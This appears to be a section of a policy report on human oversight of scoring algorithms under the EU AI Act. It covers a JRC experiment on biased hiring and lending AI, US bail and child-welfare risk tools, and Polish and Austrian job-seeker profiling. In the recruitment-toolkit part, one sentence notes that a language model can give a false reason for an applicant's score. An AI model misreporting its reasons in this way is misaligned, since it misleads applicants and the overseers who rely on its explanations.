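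In a September 2025 paper on human oversight of automated decisions, the European Data Protection Supervisor warned that a nominal overseer can give people false confidence in a system that remains just as risky. The Supervisor has authority over the EU's own institutions, not private lenders, but the warning applies to lenders too.

Neither publication gives lenders a target figure. Both are more useful for identifying sham oversight than for predicting whether a well-supported reviewer would correct a biased system. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has run tests with professionals on that question.

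### What 1,411 professionals did with biased advice

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) began *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* by recruiting 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as "applicants", so that the study would involve real decisions about real people. For the hiring half, the applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. For the lending half, they imagined receiving a loan of 100 points that would grow to 300, and chose how much they would repay.

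For each half of the study, the researchers then trained two versions of an AI model to predict who would do well. The "fair" AI used age, education, income and an interview score, which came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The discriminatory AI also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly. The researchers had first tried a technique that corrects for both kinds of bias at once, but it did not work well enough, so they removed gender and nationality instead. Calling the resulting AI "fair" is generous, because it still used age, although EU law restricts age discrimination in employment, and income, which can partly reflect gender.

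In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had a fair AI and a third had a discriminatory one. The AI graded each applicant overall and showed which characteristics had raised or lowered the grade. The researchers told the professionals in the discriminatory group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate. Those with an AI could ignore its advice. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose added up more numbers or repaid more money.

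The professionals gave the AI's advice little weight. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one.

They would have earned more by following either:

| | No AI | Fair AI: their choices | Fair AI: its advice | Discriminatory AI: their choices | Discriminatory AI: its advice |
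|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: average points repaid | 109 | 107 | 115 | 110 | 120 |
| Hiring: average correct sums | 59 | 60 | 61 | 60 | 65 |

The professionals did about as well as random selection would have. The AI's lead is probably exaggerated, because it graded the same 528 applicants it had learned from. Still, the version that discriminated was more profitable to follow, so an employer who rewards recruiters only for results would give them a reason to follow it.

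The AI's influence was small, but it pushed choices in the direction of its bias. Without AI, the professionals favoured women on average. With the fair AI, that preference disappeared. The discriminatory AI pushed them towards men. The researchers' full report describes the result as less gender discrimination overall, with a bias against women among male professionals. The conference version by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that discrimination against men turned into discrimination against women. In both accounts, telling people about the bias did not stop it from affecting them.

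The results for nationality are clearer. The discriminatory AI made the professionals less likely to choose Italians, and the effect was larger among Italian professionals, who had shown no such bias on their own. The fair AI did not remove the bias that German professionals already had.

### The overseers' own preferences

Before choosing any applicants, the professionals stated which characteristics mattered to them and which kind of applicant they preferred. Only 17% said gender was irrelevant, and only 10% said nationality was. Both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. These preferences influenced whom they chose, with or without AI.

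The researchers also tested whether a fair AI could help a prejudiced person discriminate more precisely. In their example, a woman would produce work of quality 7 and a man would produce quality 6. The employer prefers men and will hire the woman only if she is better by at least 2. An accurate AI shows him that she is better by only 1, so he hires the man. Without the AI he has to guess, and if he guesses 8 for the woman and 5 for the man, he hires her. The experiment found no sign of this effect. Preferences had about the same influence on choices whether people had the fair AI, the discriminatory one or none.

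The professionals' reports about themselves were nearly useless. Those who used the discriminatory AI rated it as fair as the others rated the fair one, even though the researchers had told them what it did. People who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than others to have followed it. A bank would therefore learn very little by asking its staff to confirm each year that they use the score critically.

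Overseers in the study "largely ignored AI advice", according to a summary from the EU Policy Lab (2024). The Commission's announcement, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), says they were "just as likely" to follow AI whether or not it was fair, which could be misread as meaning that they followed fair and unfair AI alike. In their conference paper, the researchers conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, or too little trust in the machine, rather than the automation bias that Article 14 mentions. A lender that trained this group to be more suspicious of the score would have addressed the wrong problem.

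In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They believed they judged individual circumstances and "soft" qualities better than an AI. They also complained that nobody had told them when to override it or whether their decisions had turned out well. Thirteen volunteers are not a representative sample of two professions, but most lending and hiring does lack feedback on refusals, because lenders and employers do not see how rejected applicants would have done.

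Gaudeul and colleagues recommend moving from individual oversight to a system of checks. Organisations should:

- test the decisions that people make with the AI for discrimination, as well as testing the AI alone;
- review overrides, because some will come from prejudice;
- give staff clear guidelines on when to override, and a way to justify doing so;
- show staff how their own decisions turn out and where they may be biased.

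Most of these measures use totals, so they suit a business with 50,000 applications a day. They also monitor the overseers in the same way that a lender might otherwise monitor only its software. If a reviewer approves 30% of the Germans whom the score would refuse but only 15% of the Italians, her manager can ask why even if no single override looks wrong.

### How much this shows about a real bank

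The participants worked in the relevant professions, the applicants were real, the choices had financial consequences, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. These unusual strengths make the study good evidence that the power to override, combined with a warning about bias, does not reliably prevent discrimination.

The study is much weaker evidence of how large the problem would be in a workplace. The stakes were around five euros a person. The work was adding up numbers rather than a real job, and participants saw a line in a table, such as "female, German, 18–34", instead of a CV. They criticised the choice of characteristics and the way the AI presented its advice. They also made 12 decisions without learning how any of them turned out, so they could not discover that the AI was better than they were.

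The setting also lacked nearly everything the AI Act expects of a deployer. Nobody trained the professionals as overseers, asked them to prevent discrimination or checked their choices for it. They had no colleagues to consult and faced no risk of a lawsuit. A bank with these safeguards might do better, but it might also do worse because its staff would be tired and rushed.

The experiment and the SCHUFA case differ most in how far people relied on the machine. A strong recommendation barely influenced anyone in the experiment, whereas a low SCHUFA score almost always led to refusal. Banks set rules about scores, and a clerk who lends despite a low score has to answer for it if the borrower defaults. These pressures presumably explain the difference, rather than bankers being more trusting by nature. A lender therefore cannot assume that its staff will rely on scores as little as the participants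 did or as much as the German banks did, and has to measure what they do under its own rules.

### Turning Article 14 into questions for a recruitment tool

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit to help companies that build hiring software work out what evidence to collect. Researchers and staff from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo wrote it together. The toolkit breaks the Act's technical requirements into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. It assumes a tool that uses another company's large language model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist before a person decides whom to hire.

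A question is most useful when an outsider could tell if the answer is wrong. The table paraphrases five of the questions, and the checks build on the kinds of evidence that Punzi and colleagues suggest.

| Question for the provider | What an inspector could check | What stays a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Which features of a candidate do you assume predict performance? (Article 10) | Remove one from a set of test CVs and see whether the scores change | Whether the feature has anything to do with the job |
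| Which outputs do you treat as signs of a risk? (Article 12) | Feed in skewed results and see whether the alarm goes off | How much difference between groups should trigger it |
| Do the instructions describe the limits of your data? (Article 13) | Compare the instructions with the data | Whether a busy recruiter will understand them |
| What helps overseers to interpret the output? (Article 14) | See whether the tool gives reasons for a score | Whether recruiters judge better because of them |
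| Could a fault in someone else's system cause errors in yours? (Article 15) | Score the same CVs before and after the model changes | Which faults nobody has thought of |

The question on Article 14 has the weakest check. An inspector can confirm that the recruiter sees an explanation, but not from that alone whether it helps her notice a bad score, as it is meant to. The explanation may also be false. A language model can write that it marked an applicant down for lack of experience when the real reason was a gap in her career. The test for Article 10 would help here, by filling the gap in the CV, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the score rises.

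A provider and an employer could add numerical questions about oversight, such as how many planted errors the recruiters caught and how many correct scores they wrongly changed. They could also ask how often, in the last hundred shortlists, a recruiter added someone the software had left out, and how long she had that person's CV open. These figures would not prove that the hiring was fair, but a recruiter who has never added a name is probably not overseeing the ranking, even if she states on a form that she is.

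The toolkit itself still needs this kind of test. Punzi and colleagues plan to study whether companies that use it build better products, but they have not yet done so. The toolkit has 488 questions, so a provider could easily produce a long file in which the few important answers are hard to find.

The provider will also be unable to get some answers. The Act requires the company behind the language model to give authorities detailed documentation, but the firm that builds the hiring tool is entitled to only part of it. Under the Act, the two firms are meant to fill the gap by contract. The EU's AI Office is supposed to recommend model contract terms, but Punzi and colleagues report that it has not published any.

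Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems, including the role the system played. A rejected job applicant would ask the employer, who would have to ask the tool's provider, who might have to ask the company that built the model. The recruiter who was supposed to question the score would have depended on the same chain for information, with perhaps three minutes to decide.

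## Judges and child-welfare screeners who can override a risk score

American bail judges and child-abuse hotline staff also decide within minutes with a risk score in front of them, but researchers have been able to follow what happened to many of the people affected. Their studies are the best evidence on how officials use the power to override a score. Most of the judges seem to use it badly, while the hotline staff seem to use it well.

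After an arrest in the United States, a judge sets the conditions for the defendant's release before trial. The judge may require a deposit (cash or money bail), and defendants who can't pay it stay in jail. The legal aim is to set the lightest conditions that will bring people back to court and keep the public safe. Child-welfare hotline staff receive reports that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect, and decide whether to send an investigator to the family. Many states have shown interest in scoring these reports. By 2021, 26 states had considered predictive tools for child welfare, according to a survey that *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites.

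The studies cover five tools:

| Place | What the tool predicts | What the official sees | How free the official is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky (bail) | Missing court or a new arrest before trial | A risk level (low, moderate or high) and, from June 2011, advice to release most people without money bail | Free to depart after giving a reason |
| A large mid-Atlantic city (bail) | The same, as two separate risks | Two scores from 1 to 6, a recommendation, the charges and a court officer's notes | Free to depart for any reason |
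| Dane County, Wisconsin (bail) | Missing court, new crime and new violent crime | Three scores and a recommendation for or against cash bail | Free to depart |
| Allegheny County, Pennsylvania (hotline) | Removal of the child from home within two years | One score, alongside the call and the family's records | Strongly encouraged to investigate the highest scores, though supervisors can decide otherwise |
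| A large county in Colorado (hotline) | The same | A score from 1 to 20 for each child, with no recommendation | Free to ignore the score or not look at it |

### Kentucky's judges return to old habits

In June 2011 a Kentucky law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports that a court officer phoned a judge within 24 hours of booking, described the defendant and the alleged offence, and read out a risk level from a points checklist. The judge decided in a few minutes and could depart from the recommendation just by saying something like "flight risk".

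Defendants who scored below 14 on the checklist, which ran from 0 to 24 points, counted as low or moderate risk. They made up 90% of cases, but judges had been waiving money bail for only 32% of defendants. A cutoff of 4 points would have matched existing practice. By choosing 14, the legislature made a policy decision in favour of release that the predictions did not require.

Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, used data on more than a million criminal cases to study the law's effects. In the first months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020), but more than half of that gain was gone by the start of 2016. The law had even less effect on how many defendants left jail, presumably because many who have to post money manage to find it. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that full compliance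 would have raised the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 points, but it rose by four. Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased, so some of the judges' reluctance may have been justified.

Albright tested whether judges in Kentucky were responding to the risk prediction or to the recommendation that came with it. Officers could already tell judges the risk level before June 2011, when a new law added recommendations for low- and moderate-risk cases but none for high-risk ones. In a sample of about 131,000 cases, decisions without money bail became 50% more common for the low- and moderate-risk group. Judges had used the risk levels in only about 80% of cases before the law, so part of the increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored them. After allowing for this, Albright attributes a 30% to 40% rise in such decisions in borderline cases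 to the recommendation alone. The recommendation also made people charged with a misdemeanour who had no risk factors about 15 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, although the checklist could have given judges almost no new information about them.

Albright's explanation is that judges want to avoid blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can show that a person who was jailed would have caused no trouble. A recommendation to release reduces the blame for the visible mistake, because the judge can point to the legislature that wrote the recommendation. This is the reverse of Elish's accidents, in which the operator took the blame for other people's design. The results fit Albright's explanation but don't prove it, since judges may also have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes.

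In an earlier study of Kentucky, which Green cites, Albright found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. Stevenson, however, found that the law had no effect on racial disparities. Both findings can be true if the unequal overrides preserved an existing gap that full compliance might have narrowed.

The evidence from Kentucky therefore supports Green's view that discretion can bring back the inconsistency and bias a tool was meant to reduce. It supports his claim about accuracy less strongly, because a count of overrides does not show which ones were wrong.

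### Outcomes that nobody can observe

To identify the wrong overrides, a researcher would need to know how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Lenders have the same difficulty with the applicants they refuse. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decisions being studied also determine which outcomes researchers can see.

The missing outcomes can reverse a conclusion about whether overrides help. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 100 people, but a judge jails 20 of them. Of the 80 she releases, eight miss court or are arrested again. The court's records don't show what the other 20 would have done if released. If none of them would have missed court or been arrested, she jailed them needlessly, and releasing everyone would have led to the same eight failures. If all 20 would have, releasing everyone would have led to 28 failures, and each of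 her overrides prevented one.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a mid-Atlantic city. They could not observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so they assumed first the best and then the worst about all of them. Under those assumptions, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

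They narrowed this range by using the court's rota, which assigns defendants to judges more or less at random. The judges therefore see similar defendants, but some release more of them than others. Suppose that among defendants below a certain score, a judge who releases 80% sees 12% of them fail, and a judge who releases 90% sees 13% fail. Extending this trend suggests that about 14% would fail if a judge released everyone below that score, as the algorithm would.

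Angelova and colleagues then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. Matching the rates matters because a strict judge will have fewer failures than a lenient one simply by jailing more people. If a judge releases 83% of defendants, the fair comparison is with the 83% whom the algorithm rates safest.

### One judge in ten

The city's judges departed from the algorithm's recommendation in 18% of cases. They jailed 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of the people it recommended detaining. At the same release rates, their decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15%.

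About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overriding it at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

A court could not find these better judges by counting overrides, because both groups overrode about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They also had similar years of experience, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The two groups seem to differ in how they use facts that the algorithm leaves out. In a survey, the better judges gave far more importance to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant had money, while the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. In the court data, the weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address. These judges became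 much more likely to jail people with low risk scores after police arrested another released defendant for a serious violent crime.

These findings are the best evidence for Green's claim in this field, but they also include a clear exception to it. Discretion made decisions worse on average, although some judges can improve on an algorithm. The city can't easily act on this, because Angelova and colleagues' estimates for single judges are mostly too imprecise to show which six or so of the 62 should keep the power to override. Training is more practical. For example, the city could teach judges to consider whether a defendant can afford the bail they set.

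The estimates depend on extending the lines correctly and on assuming that only misconduct before trial matters. The second assumption is more reasonable here than in most courts, because the law requires these judges to consider nothing else. The results were also similar when the researchers analysed missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes separately.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

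In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) dealt with the missing outcomes by running an experiment. They randomly assigned first hearings in Dane County to two groups. In 948 hearings, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which calculates its scores from the defendant's age and criminal history. In the other 943, the judge decided without it, and the researchers recorded what it would have recommended.

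| | Judge without the tool | Judge with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the tool's recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| More lenient than the tool | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Harsher than the tool | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Required cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge agreed with the tool slightly more often after seeing it, but required cash bail about as often as before. Following the tool would have meant requiring cash bail in about 36% of cases.

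The random assignment makes it possible to compare error rates without knowing how every defendant would have behaved. One kind of error is to require cash bail from somebody who would have behaved without it. The number of these errors is:

*people who would behave* − *people released without cash bail who did behave*

The rate of needless cash bail is the share of all defendants who would stay out of trouble if released without it, minus the share who were released without it and did stay out of trouble. The first share is unknown, but it should be nearly the same in both groups because defendants were assigned to them at random. The second can be calculated from court records. If it is 65% in one group and 66% in the other, needless cash bail was about one percentage point less common in the second group, whatever the first share is. The opposite error, releasing someone who then misbehaves,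 can be observed directly in both groups.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The trial never let the tool decide on its own, so they could only calculate a range for how it would have compared with the judge. That range was enough to show that the tool would have made more errors than the judge for missed court dates and violent crime. It would have required cash bail from more people who would have behaved. An AI language model also did worse than the judge.

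The judge in Dane County did better than the tool, while most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than theirs. The results may differ because the trial tested only one judge, as Grimon and Mills (discussed below) point out, or because the two studies measure different things. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate constant, so they test only how well judges and the algorithm rank people by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues test the tool's recommendations, including how severe they are. A judge who ranks defendants badly but rightly considers the tool too harsh could do worse than the tool on the first measure and better on the second.

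In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai and colleagues (2020) concluded from preliminary data that the tool's recommendations may be unnecessarily severe unless a county considers new crimes and missed court dates sufficiently worse than needless bail. A tool can also change who benefits without changing overall accuracy. They saw signs that this one made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores, with no substantial effect on racial differences.

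Dane County fits Green's claim only in part. It shows that taking away the judge's discretion would have made matters worse, but not that the judge needed the tool. It also fits the wider research on courts. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews that research and finds that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

### What hotline staff caught in Allegheny County

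The Allegheny Family Screening Tool condenses hundreds of facts from public records into one score. Call workers can look up the same records but rarely have time to use them systematically. The tool is meant to help most when the call is inconclusive.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used a technical fault that had given some families the wrong score to compare the score staff saw with the one the tool should have produced. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff were equally likely to follow the recommendation whatever the family's race.

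Green acknowledges this exception, and it is a real one, because staff caught errors in live cases without being warned. But a miscalculated score is fairly easy to catch. A worker who sees a high score for a family with almost no history in the records has good reason to doubt it. The study does not show that she would also notice a bad prediction based on correctly processed records. Staff rejected wrong scores more often than right ones, but that doesn't prove they corrected more cases than they made worse.

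*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) found a smaller gap between Black and white children in the staff's decisions than in those the tool would have produced by itself. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* summarises this as workers reducing the tool's racial bias by overriding its "erroneous decisions".

The comparison does not fully support that summary. A smaller gap in investigations shows that staff treated the two groups more alike than the tool would have. Showing that the overridden decisions were wrong would also require knowing which children were in danger, and many were never investigated. The comparison is also hypothetical, because the county never let the tool decide alone, and the size of the gap depends on the score at which an automatic system is assumed to start an investigation.

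The finding can also support opposing arguments. The county's human services department has defended the tool by saying that supervisors have "full discretion", and it expects few adverse effects because workers are willing to use their own judgement. Green would answer that the county should fix such a tool or stop using it. A third reading is that the tool contributed to the improvement. Grimon and Mills report that two studies found smaller racial disparities in decisions after agencies adopted hotline tools than before. The people and the tool together may have done better than either would have alone, in which case it makes little sense to treat one as the source of bias and the other as its remedy.

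### A randomised trial on a Colorado hotline

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested this more directly. Their trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children in one of Colorado's largest counties. They randomised whether staff could see a family's scores, and families reported again stayed in the same group.

Teams of about five people met each weekday morning to review new reports. One member read the caller's account aloud, others looked up records, and then someone, usually the supervisor, checked the score. A score of 1 meant a less than 0.5% chance that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years, and a score of 20 meant a 48% chance. The teams discussed each case until everyone agreed, and they chose to investigate about 30% of cases.

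The tool was quite good at predicting removals, but it relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and used no information from the current report. A child with no history would get a low score even if the caller described sexual abuse, which state law requires the county to investigate. The tool would also give a high score to a child with a long history, even if the new allegation did not amount to abuse or neglect. Staff practised with examples like these before the trial, so they knew in advance when the score would be misleading.

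Grimon and Mills measured harm using statewide hospital records. This largely avoids the missing outcomes problem, because an injured child can turn up in hospital whether or not anyone investigated the family. The measure is still imperfect, because children have accidents in safe homes and some abused children never see a doctor.

In the group whose scores staff could see, hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (*p* = 0.046). That difference is small, but most children in either group had no serious harm to prevent. Children placed in foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than the rest, about nine times the improvement. The number of children in the worst 1% of the index was about 60% lower, although the researchers had not planned this comparison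 in advance.

The county achieved this by sending investigators more often to children who later proved to be at risk, and less often to those in better health. It did not investigate more families, or more of those with high scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score let staff skip searching through the family's history and focus on what had changed. The benefits came mostly in complicated cases, including those where the team had recorded that it was unsure.

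The results on race are encouraging but uncertain. Without the tool, teams investigated Black children far more often than other children, even after the researchers allowed for differences in risk. With it, they investigated fewer Black children with low scores, and harm to these children did not noticeably rise. Only about 170 of the children (3.6%) were recorded as Black. The gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also halved, but chance could explain this.

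The experiment shows that the tool helped people, but it could not directly test Green's claim that people don't improve on the tool, because the law did not allow an algorithm to decide alone. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated strictly by score, or had required an investigation above a certain score. The staff probably did better than either policy would have, and they investigated fewer Hispanic and low-income children. These estimates are good evidence against a general claim that discretion doesn't help, but they are weaker than the experimental results.

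The main result also needs to be replicated. It only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the results for several individual types of hospital visit reached it only among children referred in the first year. COVID disrupted a similar trial at another agency, and that trial ended up too small to measure effects on children.

### Information, time and blame

The most convincing explanation for the difference between hotlines and courts is that hotline staff had more information that the algorithm lacked. Colorado's teams had the caller's account, which the tool could not use and which was often the most important information in the case. The score and the account drew on different information, so staff could combine them without guessing whether the tool had already counted something. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges usually decided from a written report before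 the hearing, without speaking to the defendant. Much of that report was criminal history that the algorithm had already used.

But extra information was not enough. The city's judges also saw the detailed charges, the defendant's housing situation and an officer's warnings, and only a tenth of them used this information well. Colorado's staff probably benefited from knowing which facts the tool left out and why those facts mattered. Working in teams may also have helped, because a hotline worker must persuade four colleagues, whereas a judge who overreacts to a recent murder has no colleague to object. The tool reduced disparities more in larger teams, although the county did not assign people to teams at random.

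The time available explains less than one might expect, since Kentucky's judges and the hotline teams both had a few minutes for each case. But the teams could divide the work, and the score reduced the time they spent looking things up.

Judges and hotline staff both get poor feedback on their decisions. Judges hear about their mistakes only when they release someone, so they learn to be cautious whether or not caution is warranted. Hotline staff don't see most of the harm they fail to prevent, but they do get new reports about many of the same families. Children in the Colorado trial were the subject of 2.2 reports on average, and a new report gives some indication of whether the last decision was right.

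Judges and child-welfare screeners face different incentives. A judge can require money bail from as many people as she likes, and the defendants and the jail bear the burden. A child-protection agency has a limited number of investigators, so each needless visit takes time from another family. Screeners may fear blame for a child's death as much as judges fear blame for a murder, but they cannot protect themselves by investigating everyone.

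Elections increase the pressure on judges. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. A judge who seems to use the algorithm diligently during a campaign might therefore be worried mostly about press coverage.

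Finally, Colorado's tool gave staff a risk score but no recommended action. A recommendation also involves a judgment about how cautious the official should be, and Kentucky's judges disagreed with the legislature about that. Some of what looks like bad oversight in the courts may be disagreement about policy.

### How far this applies to Article 14

All five places gave officials some power to depart from the score, an ability Article 14(4)(d) of the AI Act requires. The results ranged from harmful to helpful, so a working override function is very little evidence that a provider's system will benefit from human oversight.

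In Dane County the judge rejected about a quarter of the recommendations even after seeing them, and the city's judges rejected over half of the recommendations to detain. Automation bias, the only bias that Article 14 names, was therefore not the judges' main problem either. As with the recruiters and bankers in the Commission's experiment, training that only made these judges more sceptical would not address their main problem.

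The Colorado case also supports Sterz and colleagues' complaint that Article 14 leaves out the system's input. Staff never received an explanation of why a particular child scored 17, but they knew what kind of information went into the score and had other information to compare it with. A provider of a similar tool might improve oversight more by telling staff plainly what the score ignores than by generating an explanation for each case.

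The figures themselves may not hold in Europe. Few European judges face partisan elections, and European courts rely much less on cash bail, so there is no reason to expect the share of judges who do worse than an algorithm to be 90% there too. The AI Act also might not cover all of these tools. A points checklist like Kentucky's may be too simple to count as AI. A hotline score does not fit clearly into the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes eligibility for essential public services, because families do not apply for child-abuse investigations.

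The research methods are easier to transfer. A European agency could withhold a score from staff in a random selection of cases, as Dane County and Colorado did, and compare the results. Staff would still make every decision. The agency would need many cases and an outcome it can observe for everyone, such as hospital visits. Colorado's trial, with 4,681 children, was barely large enough to detect an improvement. A small town that buys the same tool could not test on its own whether its staff use it well, so the provider or a national authority would have to organise a trial across many towns.

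## Government profiling of job-seekers, benefit claimants and air passengers

The evidence on European government algorithms comes mostly from auditors, courts and official inquiries, not from trials like Colorado's. It shows what happens to a human check when the office is short of time, or when the rule the official has to apply is itself the problem, but it can't be used to measure how much an official improves on a score. Poland's job centres, Austria's employment service, the Dutch tax administration and the EU's air-passenger system all formally put a person in charge.

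### Poland's three profiles

Polish job centres used an automated system between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people and allocate help to them, according to GISWatch. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that the system used 24 facts about each person. Eight came from registration, such as age, gender, disability and length of unemployment, and a clerk collected the rest in an interview. The questions sounded open, but the clerk had to fit each reply into a fixed list, such as the 22 permitted answers to "What is the main obstacle to returning to the job market?"

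The resulting score put the person into one of three profiles. The shares below are HIIG's:

| Profile | Share of the unemployed | Typical member | Help in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2% | Well qualified and likely to find work soon | Little needed, though training vouchers or start-up money were possible |
| II | 65% | Short of some skills, but promising | Most of the job centre's resources |
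| III | 33% | Chronically ill, disabled or addicted | Very little |

A wrong profile could deny someone a training place. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, found that profiling excluded many unemployed people from such programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal. In practice, the clerk was the main safeguard, because the software let her accept or refuse the result.

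Early statistics suggest that clerks refused the system's result in just under one case in 100. It is hard to believe that they refused so few because the system was nearly always right. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% concluded that the system should change. Even if every refusal had come from that 44%, and those centres handled a proportionate share of cases, their clerks would still have accepted about 98% of the results.

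AlgorithmWatch gives two reasons. Clerks mostly lacked the time to consider a decision in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. Like Kentucky's bail judges in Albright's account, clerks could avoid blame by following the recommendation. The ministry's conflicting aims had made this worse. It presented the system as advice and left the final decision to staff, but it also wanted offices across the country to decide in the same way, and every override made their decisions less uniform.

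The override rate may understate how much discretion clerks used. In many offices staff effectively left the decision to the computer, but in others the profile was one part of a wider assessment, and some staff adjusted the outcome to what the unemployed person expected. A clerk who wanted somebody in profile II could also have picked an answer from the list of 22 that made that result more likely, and this would not have counted as an override.

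*How context matters* (2025), a study of the Polish system, identifies four kinds of influence on what frontline staff can do: policy, the organisation, the profession and the technology. Earlier research on oversight had concentrated on the limits of human thinking. Teaching these clerks about automation bias would not have given them more time or made them less afraid of their supervisors.

Outsiders ended the scheme. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, went to court to obtain some details, then published the interview questions and scoring rules, which some people used to game the result. The national audit office found the system ineffective, and potentially discriminatory because it scored women differently from men and was more likely to put single mothers, disabled people and rural residents in profile III. The Human Rights Commissioner took a narrower complaint to the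 Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have determined what data the tool could use. The government then proposed to abolish profiling by December 2019.

One clerk could hardly have found the pattern that the auditors found. She could have moved a single mother from profile III to profile II, but the scoring rules would have treated the next single mother as they had treated the first. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) traces the gaps between Polish law and the algorithm to political decisions made while officials were developing it.

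### Austria's "second opinion"

Austria's employment service, the AMS, designed a similar tool with far more protection for the adviser's judgement. It estimated a job-seeker's chance of working a certain number of days within a set period, and sorted people into high, medium and low prospects. The inputs included age, gender, education, health and care responsibilities. Slides in NEGZ's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025) list the safeguards: the score counted as a "second opinion", advisers had to discuss it with the job-seeker and record any disagreement, and the service would watch for advisers who routinely adopted the score.

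The AMS planned to make the tool compulsory from January 2021, but the data protection authority banned it in August 2020. The authority objected that no law clearly permitted this kind of profiling. It also argued that the adviser's final say rested only on internal guidelines, which nobody outside the AMS could enforce, and that some advisers might rely on the score alone.

The courts then disagreed about how much the adviser's final say mattered. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020 because the guidelines left the decision to advisers. It held that whether advisers would copy the score in practice was a separate question. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), overturned that judgment two weeks after the EU court's SCHUFA ruling. It reasoned that guidelines and training might show that the grouping did not depend *solely*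 on the score, but that the score could still be *decisive*. The lower court had to find out what else advisers would consider and how much weight they would give it.

On 1 September 2025 the lower court again ruled for the AMS. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, the court found that advisers were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the score in individual cases. They could see a detailed explanation of each classification and ask a specialist in their office to check it, and the software could not overwrite their corrections. Their training covered factors the score left out, such as motivation, debt and housing. Staff on the Colorado hotline also knew which facts their tool left out.

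The AMS's design was good, but the compulsory system never ran, so nobody will learn whether busy advisers would have resisted routinely accepting the score. The court relied on guidelines, training and controls, and saw no sign that advisers would let the score decide. Poland's system also let staff refuse the result, but clerks did so in no more than 1 in 100 cases. A court that read only the Polish rules might have expected more refusals. The AMS at least planned to watch for routine acceptance.

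The Public Employment Service (AMS) no longer has the algorithm that an Austrian court (BVwG) found compliant with the GDPR. In The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*, the head of the AMS says that the ban forced the service to delete work worth about €2.5 million in autumn 2020, and that it will not revive the project. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) nevertheless describes the ruling as supporting the tool's "continued use". It also notes that the authority could still attempt an extraordinary appeal.

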